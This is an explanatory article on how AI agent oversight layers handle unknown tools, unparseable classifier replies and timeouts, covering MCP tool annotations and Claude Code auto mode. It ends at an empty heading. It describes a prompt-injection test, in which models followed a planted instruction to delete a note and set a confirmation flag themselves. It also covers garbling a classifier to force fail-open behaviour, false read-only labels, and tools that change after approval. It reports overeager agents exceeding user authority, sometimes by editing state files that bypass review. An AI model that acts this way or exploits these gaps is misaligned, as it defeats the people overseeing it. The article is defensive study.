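# How agent oversight systems should handle unknown tools, failed classification and timeouts

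## What happens when an automatic check cannot decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a request to run an operation such as a shell command, a file edit or a call to a web service. Coding agents change repositories this way, and personal assistants read messages and act on people's accounts. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced where the model outputs of 40 popular open-source agents go. They found that 48% of these outputs can determine which operation runs next or run as code, and that 73% of those go only to the program or other models, not to a person.

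Developers often put an oversight layer between a model and its tools. This software examines a tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a reviewer. Some oversight layers apply written rules, while others use a classifier, a model that reads the proposed action and decides whether it may run. Sometimes neither method produces a decision, and the layer still has to handle the call.

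Suppose an agent is tidying a staging database, a copy of a company's live database where engineers test changes. Someone connected a new tool server this morning, with a tool named archive_records. The agent proposes to call archive_records on every order older than a year. The oversight layer has rules for reading tables and deleting rows, but none for archive_records.

### Missing knowledge, missing judgment, missing time

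An unknown tool is one for which the oversight layer has no rule and no trusted description of its effects. A description isn't trusted automatically because it usually comes from whoever supplies the tool. The tool's name may not make its effects clear either. For example, archiving old orders could mean copying them to cheaper storage, moving them there, setting a flag on each row, or deleting the originals a month later.

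A tool with a familiar name can still be unknown in this sense. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an oversight layer that checks each call against formally specified rules. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, including general shell commands. The shell is a familiar tool, but its effects depend on the command it is given. Some agents don't check whether a tool is known at all. Weng and colleagues found actions that ran without proper validation in 28 of the 40 systems they studied, and one of these, Goose, accepts names of tools that were never offered to the model.

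Suppose the layer passes the archive_records call to a classifier with a complete and accurate description, and the reply comes back empty, breaks off halfway, or reads "looks like routine maintenance" where the program expected "allow" or "block". The layer had the information it needed but has no usable judgment. Programs can easily treat such a reply as a decision. STORM, an article-writing system in the same study, sends a user's topic to a model and asks for exactly "Yes." or "No.", but the code only checks whether the reply begins with "No". It therefore treats a lowercase "no", or a refusal to answer, as approval.

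In the remaining case, the classifier works properly but returns its result too late. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that screens the prompts developers send to coding agents, waits ten seconds for a result by default. Queueing alone can take longer than that. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that puts every tool call through a model, one at a time, at roughly 2.8 calls per second in one configuration. If 40 calls arrive together, the last one waits about 14 seconds.

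When a check ends in an error, an unreadable answer or a timeout, the layer has no usable decision. Retrying may well fix a dropped connection or a slow reply, but it won't supply the missing facts about archive_records.

A timeout of the check is also easy to confuse with a timeout of the tool. If the check times out, archive_records has not run, and checking again does no harm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes the other case, in which the connection drops after the server has begun or finished the action. The agent then cannot tell whether the orders have moved, and repeating the call may do the work twice. To prevent this, Sankar and colleagues record an allowed call before the tool starts, so that the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

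### The possible responses

Faced with a call that it cannot decide, an oversight layer has seven things it can do.

- Allow it. The work goes on, and whatever archive_records does, it does.
- Block it and tell the agent. What the refusal contains makes a difference. When Sankar and colleagues returned the broken rule and a hint in place of a bare denial, task success rose for four of the five models they tested.
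- Retry the check. This needs a limit, and one limit for the whole system: if three layers of software each make three attempts, one failure becomes 27 requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) has a rule for this, that one stated bound covers the time and the attempts of a failure episode and that no layer retries what another layer has retried.
- Ask a second reviewer, usually a slower and more careful model. It may cope with an ambiguous action. It will do little for an unknown tool if it sees the same description as the first.
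- Ask a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) the agent may revise a faulty call up to a set number of times; after that the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the whole history. People can find out what archive_records does, by asking the colleague who connected it, but each question interrupts somebody.
- Run the call in a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and system functions that an agent's commands can reach. A sandbox around the agent's own computer confines a shell command well. It does much less about archive_records, which runs on somebody else's server; there the equivalent would be a disposable copy of the database.
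- Stop the whole run. This suits a failure that casts doubt on everything the agent is doing, and it abandons any work in progress.

Passing the decision to a person or to a slower, more careful reviewer is called escalation. That reviewer may also fail to answer, so every chain of reviewers needs a default for when none of them decides. In most designs, the default is either to allow or to block the action.

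### Fail open and fail closed

When a check fails, a system that fails open lets the action run, and one that fails closed stops it. PolicyGuard fails closed on timeouts, service errors, replies it cannot parse and decision values it does not recognise.

Weng and colleagues describe a safety check that fails open in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. The optional check sends each proposed tool call to a model, which must answer allow, deny or ask the user. If the reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request fails, the code returns "allow". Five of the six paths through the function let the call run. Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but the function has already replaced the error with an ordinary approval. So a system can contain components that fail closed and still fail open as a whole. The study found what it calls fail-open handling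 in 30 of the 40 systems. That figure overstates the danger somewhat, since the category includes any default that a program substitutes for a bad reply, and some of those defaults are cautious.

Failing closed takes more careful coding than it seems. Suppose a rule forbids archiving orders under legal dispute, and one order is missing its dispute field. A careless program treats the missing field as "not in dispute" and allows the call. Sankar and colleagues avoid this error by treating "false" and "could not evaluate" as different results. Their system allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, it meets every requirement that applies, no prohibition applies, and every relevant rule ran without an error.

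The direction of failure shifts two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Write $p$ and $n$ for these rates when the check does return a verdict, and $q$ for the share of calls on which it returns none. If $q$ is the same for harmless and dangerous calls, then

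| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail open | $(1-q)p$ | $(1-q)n + q$ |
| Fail closed | $(1-q)p + q$ | $(1-q)n$ |

With invented figures of $p$ = 5%, $n$ = 10% and $q$ = 2%, failing open blocks 4.9% of harmless calls and allows 11.8% of harmful ones, while failing closed blocks 6.9% and allows 9.8%. These differences stay small only if failures are random. Secure Code Warrior's *New risk category on the OWASP Top Ten*, an account of a well-known list of web security risks, warns that attackers can manipulate flawed error handling. An attacker who can plant text that reliably garbles the classifier's reply raises $q$ to 100% for the calls they target, and all of those calls run if the system fails open.

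Neither setting helps when the check returns a readable but wrong verdict. *Governed MCP* notes that its own gateway's rule for an unavailable model does not cover a model that returns a well-formed but mistaken probability.

### Fail-safe defaults

The case for refusing when in doubt predates AI agents. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is the fail-safe default, under which the system refuses access unless something explicitly permits it.

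They assume that the designers of a large system will think some objects through badly. If the system denies access unless a rule permits it, the typical mistake is a missing permit, and someone who should have access is refused and reports it. When access is instead allowed unless a rule prohibits it, the typical mistake is a missing prohibition. Someone then gets access who should not have it, and nothing in normal use draws attention to the mistake.

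In the archive_records case, an oversight layer with a list of permitted tools stops the call, the tidying stalls, and an engineer finds out why. A layer with a list of forbidden tools, such as delete_rows and drop_table, lets archive_records through because nobody thought to forbid it. The mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, until somebody looks for an old order.

A fail-safe default applies to a call that no rule permits, even when the check is working, while failing closed applies when the check itself breaks down. The oversight layer in the example needs both, because it has no rule for the tool and may not get an answer from the classifier.

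How much the default reduces task success depends on how many permissions have been written down. Sankar and colleagues tested their system on simulated customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms, where they had written 45 rules for 43 tools. With feedback on refusals, task success went from 72.7% to 70.9%, not a significant change. On the attack benchmark, they gave the agent permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Still, missing write permissions seem to have caused most of the drop on harmless tasks, because success did not change in the telecoms part of the attack benchmark, where those tasks needed no writes.

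The 1975 argument also assumes that somebody notices the refusal, and agents weaken that assumption. An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another way to reach the same goal, and if nobody is watching the session, nobody complains. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

### When blocking is not the safe state

Building codes have had to address this problem for doors. An electromagnetic lock on an exit keeps intruders out, but if it stays locked without power, a fire that cuts the power also traps the people inside. US workplace rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) therefore bar any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if it fails. For doors with a release switch in the handle, iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026) describes a requirement that the door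 unlock for people leaving when the lock loses power. The lock trade calls this "fail safe", which can cause confusion because Saltzer and Schroeder use "fail-safe" to mean refusing access.

Whether a lock should open or stay locked when the power fails depends on the door and the hardware. The US National Institutes of Health bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) requires electric strikes on fire-rated doors to stay locked without power, because these doors have to remain latched to hold back a fire. In each case, someone worked out which state does the least harm and chose hardware that defaults to it.

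Refusing a tool call leaves the system in its current state. That is safe if the current state is sound, but in the middle of a job it may not be. Suppose the tidying takes two steps. The agent's first call, which a rule permitted, switched the staging application over to a new archive table for all orders older than a year. The second call, `archive_records`, moves those orders into the table. The database worked before the first call and would work after the second, but if the oversight system blocks the second call, the application searches an empty table and can't find the old orders.

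PolicyGuard argues for failing closed because a missed detection exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. This is reasonable for a prompt filter, since blocking a prompt leaves nothing half done, but the argument needs adjusting for a migration, which could be stopped partway through.

Part of the problem is that the oversight layer judges one call at a time. *Atomix* (2026), a system for grouping an agent's actions into transactions, uses the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Its unit is the smallest piece of work whose effects must settle together, which is usually larger than a single call. In the database example, the oversight layer would decide whether to allow archive_records before the switch to the new table, when a refusal would only delay the work.

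Once the first step has run, failing closed requires undoing it as well as refusing the second. Secure Code Warrior says that when an error occurs partway through a financial transaction, the safe course is to roll the whole transaction back and start over. In this case, rolling back means pointing the application back at the old table. For longer jobs, database engineers have a standard method called the saga pattern, which splits the work into steps and pairs each with another step that undoes it.

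If a check cannot decide when an agent is partway through a task, the oversight layer must still let the agent undo the steps it has already taken. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) builds this into the policy, where a clause that authorises an action under some condition also authorises its reversal if the condition later fails. A gateway like the one in *Governed MCP* has no such exception for an outage. It denies every tool call in the system while its checking model is unavailable, so an agent partway through a task can neither finish nor undo its work.

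Often an agent's action, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memory, found that the vast majority of the systems it covered have no way to return to a known-good state after an irreversible action based on bad records. Software that does attempt recovery also has to handle unknown tools. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that looks up an undoing action for each call the agent has made and, if it finds none, assumes that the tool had no side effects. If archive_records had already moved half of the orders, the system would not move them back.

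## Unknown tools: the default labels in the Model Context Protocol

Agents commonly reach tools like archive_records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting language models to outside data and tools. Whoever runs a service writes an MCP server for it, a program that offers tools in a standard format. The client, which is the application the agent runs in, such as a coding assistant, requests the server's list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The model then sees the list and can call any tool on it.

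The people who write an oversight layer therefore can't know in advance which tools it will have to judge. Zapier's catalogue alone has 30,000 tools across 7,000 services, according to Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*. In the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day. Agents are also making more use of tools that modify outside systems. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which such tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

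### The four labels

Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach labels to its tools, which the specification calls annotations. Four of these labels describe what a tool does, and each has a default that applies if the server leaves it out. The Model Context Protocol project's blog lists them as follows.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false |
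| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, and don't only add | true |
| idempotentHint | A repeat call with the same inputs is safe | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true |

If a tool called archive_records arrives with no labels, a client that follows the defaults must assume it changes data, may destroy some of it, may do further harm if called twice, and may exchange information with systems outside the company. So the client should ask a person before calling the tool, avoid repeating the call if the connection drops, and treat the result as text that an attacker might have written.

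If the server sets destructiveHint: false, the client can assume that the tool only adds something, for example by copying old orders into a second table. The tool still changes data, and a repeat call might make a second copy. If the server also sets idempotentHint: true, the client can assume that a repeat call has no further effect, so it can safely retry if it loses the reply to the first call. With openWorldHint: false, the client can assume that the tool works within a closed domain, which may be the company's network or a single machine, depending on where the server runs.

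The label readOnlyHint: true has the largest effect. A tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything, so destructiveHint stops mattering and the client may skip the approval prompt. The client still has to be careful with the output, because a read-only tool can fetch a hostile web page.

A read-only label would be wrong for archive_records whatever "archive" means, but the right value of destructiveHint depends on what the tool does. If it copies orders, the value is false. If it moves them, the data survives but the live table loses rows, so careful developers could disagree about the label. If the server deletes the originals a month later, the value should be true, even though nothing is deleted on the day of the call.

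### Missing, mistaken and false labels

Labels, like descriptions, come from the tool's supplier, so the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the designers discussed the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The designers chose to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The official TypeScript toolkit's documentation, in Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, is stricter and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

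A client mainly needs to distrust labels that describe a tool as safe. If it believes an unknown server that marks a tool as read-only, the tool may delete the orders without anyone being asked. Believing a label that marks a tool as destructive leads, at worst, to an unnecessary prompt.

The cautious defaults apply only when a label is missing, so they don't protect the user from a wrong one. If the developer of the tool that moves orders writes `destructiveHint: false` by mistake, a client that trusts the developer's company will act on the error. Somebody has to read the code or test the tool to find it. An attacker can also set a false label on purpose, such as `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes files. Ignoring labels from unknown servers stops that attack, unless the attacker has taken over a server that the client already trusts.

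### How many tools have labels, and how many labels are wrong

To find out how often labels are missing, Afsar randomly sampled 400 servers published as JavaScript packages to run on the user's own machine. He started each one once, without supplying credentials or fixing any that failed. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no labels. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, so a missing label mostly reflects the developer's habits and is weak evidence about the tool. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no labels, which suggests that studies of popular servers underestimate how often labels are missing.

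Tools on remote servers, which clients reach over the network, appear to be better labelled, partly because of one publisher. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested the tool list of every remote server in the registry as it stood on 27 July 2026. Of 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned a total of 98,291 tools, and 74.0% of these tools had at least one label. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and put all four labels on each. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no labels. Many destructiveHint labels also carry no information, because they are set on tools already marked as read-only. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and 3.1% were labelled destructive.

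These two counts measure only whether labels are present, not whether they are true. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on accuracy in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and used a rule-based program to flag tools that might be destructive. Two language models then read the code behind 366 of the flagged tools, with a third model settling disagreements, and judged 269 to be destructive. The definition covered any tool that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Human annotators checked a sample of 60 and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five, the models had been too strict.

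After weighting for the study's sampling method, about 5% of the destructive tools were labeled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when it includes destructive tools that the program failed to flag. Falsely reassuring labels are therefore much rarer than missing ones. The study can't distinguish mistakes from deliberate lies, and a few of these labels may be correct, since the models sometimes called reversible actions destructive.

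### What clients do with an unlabelled tool

The defaults have an effect only if the client reads them. MCP Blog (2026) describes a self-reinforcing problem in which server developers leave out labels because most clients ignore them, and client developers ignore labels because most servers leave them out.

Yao and colleagues checked what 41 popular open-source clients do with an ordinary MCP call on a fresh installation. Twenty-five were applications, and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced the call through each client's source code. A second agent from another vendor repeated the work for 20 clients and got the same results.

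| What the client does before an ordinary MCP call | Clients |
| --- | --- |
| Runs it with no approval step | 32 |
| Asks the user | 7 |
| Decides from the labels (Codex CLI) | 1 |
| Sends it to a classifier (Qwen Code) | 1 |

The 32 clients without an approval step include all 16 SDKs and applications such as Cline, Goose and LibreChat. VS Code is among the seven that ask for approval, but it doesn't ask for tools marked as read-only. A destructive label made no difference in any client except Qwen Code and Codex CLI, whose use of labels a later section covers. The clients that ask would have asked anyway, and the others ran the tool, so archive_records runs in most of these clients whether or not it is labelled.

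SDK makers can reasonably argue that approval belongs in the finished application. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a place to insert a check, but these are off until a developer turns them on.

A server can also ask for confirmation itself through a feature called elicitation, in which the client shows the server's question to the user. Some clients can't show such questions, and the specification doesn't define whether the server should then proceed or refuse. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask by default before a destructive action. When the client couldn't pass on the question, 38 of them refused, 30 went ahead, and 100 accepted a confirmation flag that the model can set without asking anyone. According to its documentation, one server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation because clients gate destructive calls themselves. Yao and colleagues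 estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server.

They also tested the result on a small server that stores notes. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Using four SDKs with default settings, four of five inexpensive models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. In some of these runs, the tool required confirm=true, which wasn't in the planted instruction. The models set the flag themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts.

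Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications to see what the cautious defaults would achieve if applications followed them. In 60.7% of the pairs, the model could use the tool without human approval. If every application required approval for every tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, that share would drop to 5.4%, made up of destructive tools wrongly given one of those labels. If every application instead displayed the servers' own questions to the user, the share would drop only to 56.7%, because so few servers send any.

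The drawback is a large number of prompts. For tools that the program had flagged but the models judged harmless, the share of pairs in which the user must answer a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who get many prompts may stop reading them, as a later section discusses.

### Reversing the default

Some developers avoid these prompts by changing the defaults before the client sees them. One example is ToolUniverse, a library of research tools for AI agents. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* sets readOnlyHint to true and destructiveHint to false by default, the opposite of the MCP values. According to a comment in the file, this is because most of the tools are read-only database queries.

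There is a good case for reversing the default. Suppose a library has 1,000 tools, of which 980 look things up and 20 change something. A client that follows MCP's defaults would interrupt a researcher for each lookup until somebody had labelled the 980 tools by hand. The reversed default labels those 980 correctly from the start, but it mislabels the 20 tools for which the label matters until somebody corrects them.

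ToolUniverse corrects some of the default labels through exceptions. It marks tools that execute Python code as destructive and tools that combine other tools as not read-only. A setting for a category of tools overrides one for a type, and a setting on the individual tool overrides both. A new tool that writes data but is in neither group is still labelled read-only unless its developer changes the label. The setting for tools that combine others also leaves destructiveHint at false, so a combination that includes a deletion is wrongly labelled non-destructive by default.

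Another problem is that the file replaces only the values that the developer supplies and keeps its defaults for the rest. A developer who adds archive_records and sets destructiveHint to true, but doesn't set readOnlyHint, gets a tool marked as both destructive and read-only. Since destructiveHint has no meaning on a read-only tool, a client that follows the specification may run the tool without asking.

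The reversal also hides whether anyone has classified a tool. A missing label shows that nobody has, but a `readOnlyHint: true` from ToolUniverse could have been set by a developer who examined the tool or filled in by the configuration file. A client that has marked the server as trusted will treat both cases the same way.

Other frameworks infer labels from the tool's name. PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, describes a function that does this, though the framework keeps the cautious MCP defaults. The function labels a tool read-only if its name contains a word such as "show", "get", "find" or "query", safe to call repeatedly if it contains "set" or "update", and limited to a closed domain if it contains "memory" or "session". This works for a tool called memory.show, but one called run_query might accept any database command,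 including one that deletes a table, and find_and_replace changes every file it matches.

The results of the flagging program in the study by Yao and colleagues suggest that a tool's name often doesn't show that the tool is destructive. The program looked for verbs such as "delete", "send" and "deploy" in tool names, and also used labels, warnings in descriptions and confirmation code. In 40 repositories that the researchers examined completely, it extracted 188 destructive tools but failed to flag 134 of them, so a rule that treated every unflagged tool as safe would have let most of the destructive ones through. The error rates don't carry over to PraisonAI's function, which looks for signs of safety rather than danger.

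Asking the developer one simple question about each action is a more reliable way to save work. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), a product announcement, describes a catalogue in which each action is marked as a read, write, delete, search or execute action, and software derives the MCP labels from that. The developer can still answer wrongly, but has at least made a judgment about each action.

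### Tools that change after approval

Suppose an engineer looks into archive_records, finds that it copies orders to cheaper storage, and approves it. A month later, the supplier changes it to delete the originals. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, explains that clients typically tie an approval to the tool's name or to the session and don't recheck the full definition. In its example, a user approves a wallpaper tool that later starts to search their documents for financial files and upload them. The name and version number stay the same, so nothing prompts the client to request approval again. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

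A client could detect many of these changes by storing a fingerprint of the tool's name, description, inputs and labels at approval. If a newly fetched definition has a different fingerprint, the client would treat the tool as unknown and ask for approval again. This probably wouldn't cause many extra prompts. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions in the registry, though individual tools may change more often than server descriptions.

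Since the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, tool lists no longer vary from one connection to the next, so a difference between two lists is more likely to be a real change (Model Context Protocol, 2026, changelog). The revision also lets clients keep a list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol, 2026, announcement). A client that relies on its stored copy won't see a new definition until that time runs out.

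A fingerprint also misses any change to a tool's code that leaves its definition the same. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a mail server package whose users unknowingly began leaking the content of their email. They had set their systems to run the latest version, a common practice. Pinning the package to an exact version would have kept the new code out until somebody chose to install it. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review updates regularly.

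Users can pin only software that runs on their own machines. In August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in Afsar's count were available only as remote services, whose operators can replace the code at any time. The tool archive_records runs on such a server, so the engineer can protect the data better by limiting what the tool can reach, for example by giving it a database account that can copy orders but can't delete them. The MCP project's blog similarly advises client developers to base safety guarantees on enforced controls and to use labels from untrusted servers only as information.

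Another remedy is a registry whose staff compare a server's labels with its source code before listing it. Craig McLuckie (2026), chief executive of Stacklok, which sells such a service, argues that a client could then rely on the registry's labels and keep the cautious defaults for everything else. He gives no figures on how often a review catches a wrong label. A review applies only to the version the reviewers read, so it works best with pinning. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that registries check at publication whether descriptions match the code. It also recommends that clients disable a tool already in use, or switch to a safer one, when its behaviour departs from its description.

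### One name, many actions

Even an accurate label can be too coarse. Suppose the server replaces archive_records with manage_records, which lists, archives or deletes records depending on an input. The tool has one set of labels for all three actions. If the developer marks it as destructive, a client that follows the label asks for approval whenever the agent lists orders. If the developer marks it as read-only because agents mostly use it for listing, the client also allows deletions without approval.

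The Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations has not settled whether the protocol should allow labels that change between calls. Under one proposal, the client would send a call's inputs to the server ahead of time and receive labels for that call. Honest developers could then label their tools more precisely, but the labels would still come from the server, so a client would have no more reason to trust them than before.

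Developers can already solve much of the problem by offering one tool per action. If list_orders, archive_orders and delete_orders are separate tools, each can have an accurate label. A client can then allow list_orders and ask before running the other two, and an engineer can approve archive_orders without approving delete_orders.

Splitting doesn't work for a shell or a tool that runs Python code, because the number of possible actions is unlimited. The only accurate label for such a tool is the most cautious one, and a client that follows it asks about every command, even one that lists the files in a folder. An oversight layer has to examine each command to separate harmless ones from dangerous ones.

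## Claude Code auto mode: a classifier that blocks when it has no answer

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files, runs shell commands and calls MCP tools on a developer's machine. In Manual mode it asks the user before most of these actions. In auto mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the last week of March 2026. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced it as the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later releases extended this to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Users who haven't picked another mode now depend on how auto mode handles an unknown tool or a missing classifier verdict.

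### The decision order

Claude Code checks each proposed action against a fixed series of steps, and the first one that matches determines the outcome. Anthropic documents the order as follows.

1. Explicit rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory run without review.
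3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

A general permission would be too broad for some actions. The classifier checks any edit to a protected path, such as a settings file, even if the path is in the working directory or an allow rule covers the edit. No allow rule can approve a recognised command to delete a critical path, such as `rm -rf /`. The supplier of an MCP tool can also mark it as needing a person's answer, and Claude Code then prompts the user directly.

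The tool archive_records matches no rule, and it isn't on Claude Code's fixed list of tools that can't change anything, which covers built-in functions such as file search. Auto mode therefore sends the call to the classifier for review, its default for unknown actions, as it does with shell commands, web requests and calls to other outside tools. Most of the clients that Yao and colleagues examined would simply run the call, while a system that allows only listed tools would refuse it.

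When Claude Code sends its own request to the classifier, the request contains the user's messages, the project's instruction file (CLAUDE.md) and the agent's tool calls other than reads and searches. For archive_records, the classifier gets the tool's name and inputs, which don't show that the supplier deletes the originals a month later.

Anthropic ranks the classifier's own rules in four tiers. Hard-deny rules, such as the one against data theft, block an action whatever the user has said. Soft-deny rules block it unless an allow exception covers it or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

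An action that matches no block rule appears to run. If so, the rules are a list of prohibitions, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Anthropic compensates with broad wording. One rule covers deleting any stateful resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name, unless a more specific rule applies. This rule would stop archive_records only if the classifier recognised the call as a deletion.

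### Why auto mode suspends broad allow rules

In Manual mode, a user can write allow rules to see fewer prompts. The rule `Bash(npm test)` permits only the command that runs a project's tests. `Bash(*)` permits every shell command, and `Bash(python*)` permits any Python program, which is nearly as broad.

Claude Code applies explicit rules before the classifier, so a broad allow rule would let the most dangerous commands run without reaching it. When auto mode starts, Claude Code therefore suspends rules that allow blanket shell access, free use of an interpreter or package-manager run commands, and it restores them when auto mode ends. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell, with 5% allowing every command and another 43% having interpreter rules. For many users, auto mode would do very little if these rules stayed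 in force.

Narrow allow rules stay in force, but some permit more than they appear to. A rule that matches only the start of a script's command may also permit a destructive option that the user never considered. The `autoMode.classifyAllShell` setting closes this gap by suspending all allow rules for shell commands, but each command must then wait for the classifier's verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls auto mode's list of suspended rules a best effort and says that any such list will be incomplete.

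### A quick filter, then a slower second look

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It first reads the action and answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs; if it is yes, the model reads the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked. Because only the final instruction changes, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first pass.

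Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 generated attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

| | False positive rate, real calls | False negative rate, overeager actions | False negative rate, synthetic data theft |
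| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the quick filter has flagged, so it can't add a false positive or catch an action that the filter missed. At the rates measured in the test, it reduces wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 harmless calls. In 1,000 attempts at data theft, it lets through about 39 that the filter had stopped.

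Without the second stage, auto mode would be hard to use, because it calls in the user after 20 blocks in a session. The first stage alone has a false positive rate of 8.5%, so a well-behaved agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked calls, compared with about 5,000 at the 0.4% rate of both stages together.

Anthropic also tested what the classifier should read. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for an action, for instance by claiming that the user has implicitly approved it. It removes tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic included both. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the prose and tool results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

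In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it recognised a force push as dangerous but accepted "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

### What 52 cases can show

A 17% miss rate on 52 cases means about nine misses. If the 52 were a random sample of overeager actions, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, would run from about 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 synthetic cases, it runs from about 4% to 7%. The 52 cases are enough to show that misses aren't rare, but too few to distinguish a classifier that misses one action in ten from one that misses one in four.

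The 52 cases also weren't a random sample. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and they may be harder to catch. Anthropic also used this set to tune the quick filter and compare the possible inputs, so the classifier may do worse on new cases. *Overeager Coding Agents*, a 2026 benchmark paper, criticizes vendors' own tests for covering one agent on a closed set.

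The 52 cases also don't show how often an agent attempts something dangerous. At a 17% miss rate, many more dangerous actions would get through if an agent attempted one a day than if it attempted one a year. The figures describe the launch version, and Anthropic has since changed the model and many of the rules.

An outside test on a deliberately hard set of requests produced much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on servers and software deployments. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which resources to touch, how much damage an error could do or how risky the action was. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

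Part of the reason is the decision order. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits to project files, which the classifier never receives. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them through version control, which records every change to the code. But when the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a state file. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's because the work was so different. The figures do suggest that the classifier is weakest where the user's permission is vague, as does Anthropic's review of its own misses.

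### When no verdict arrives

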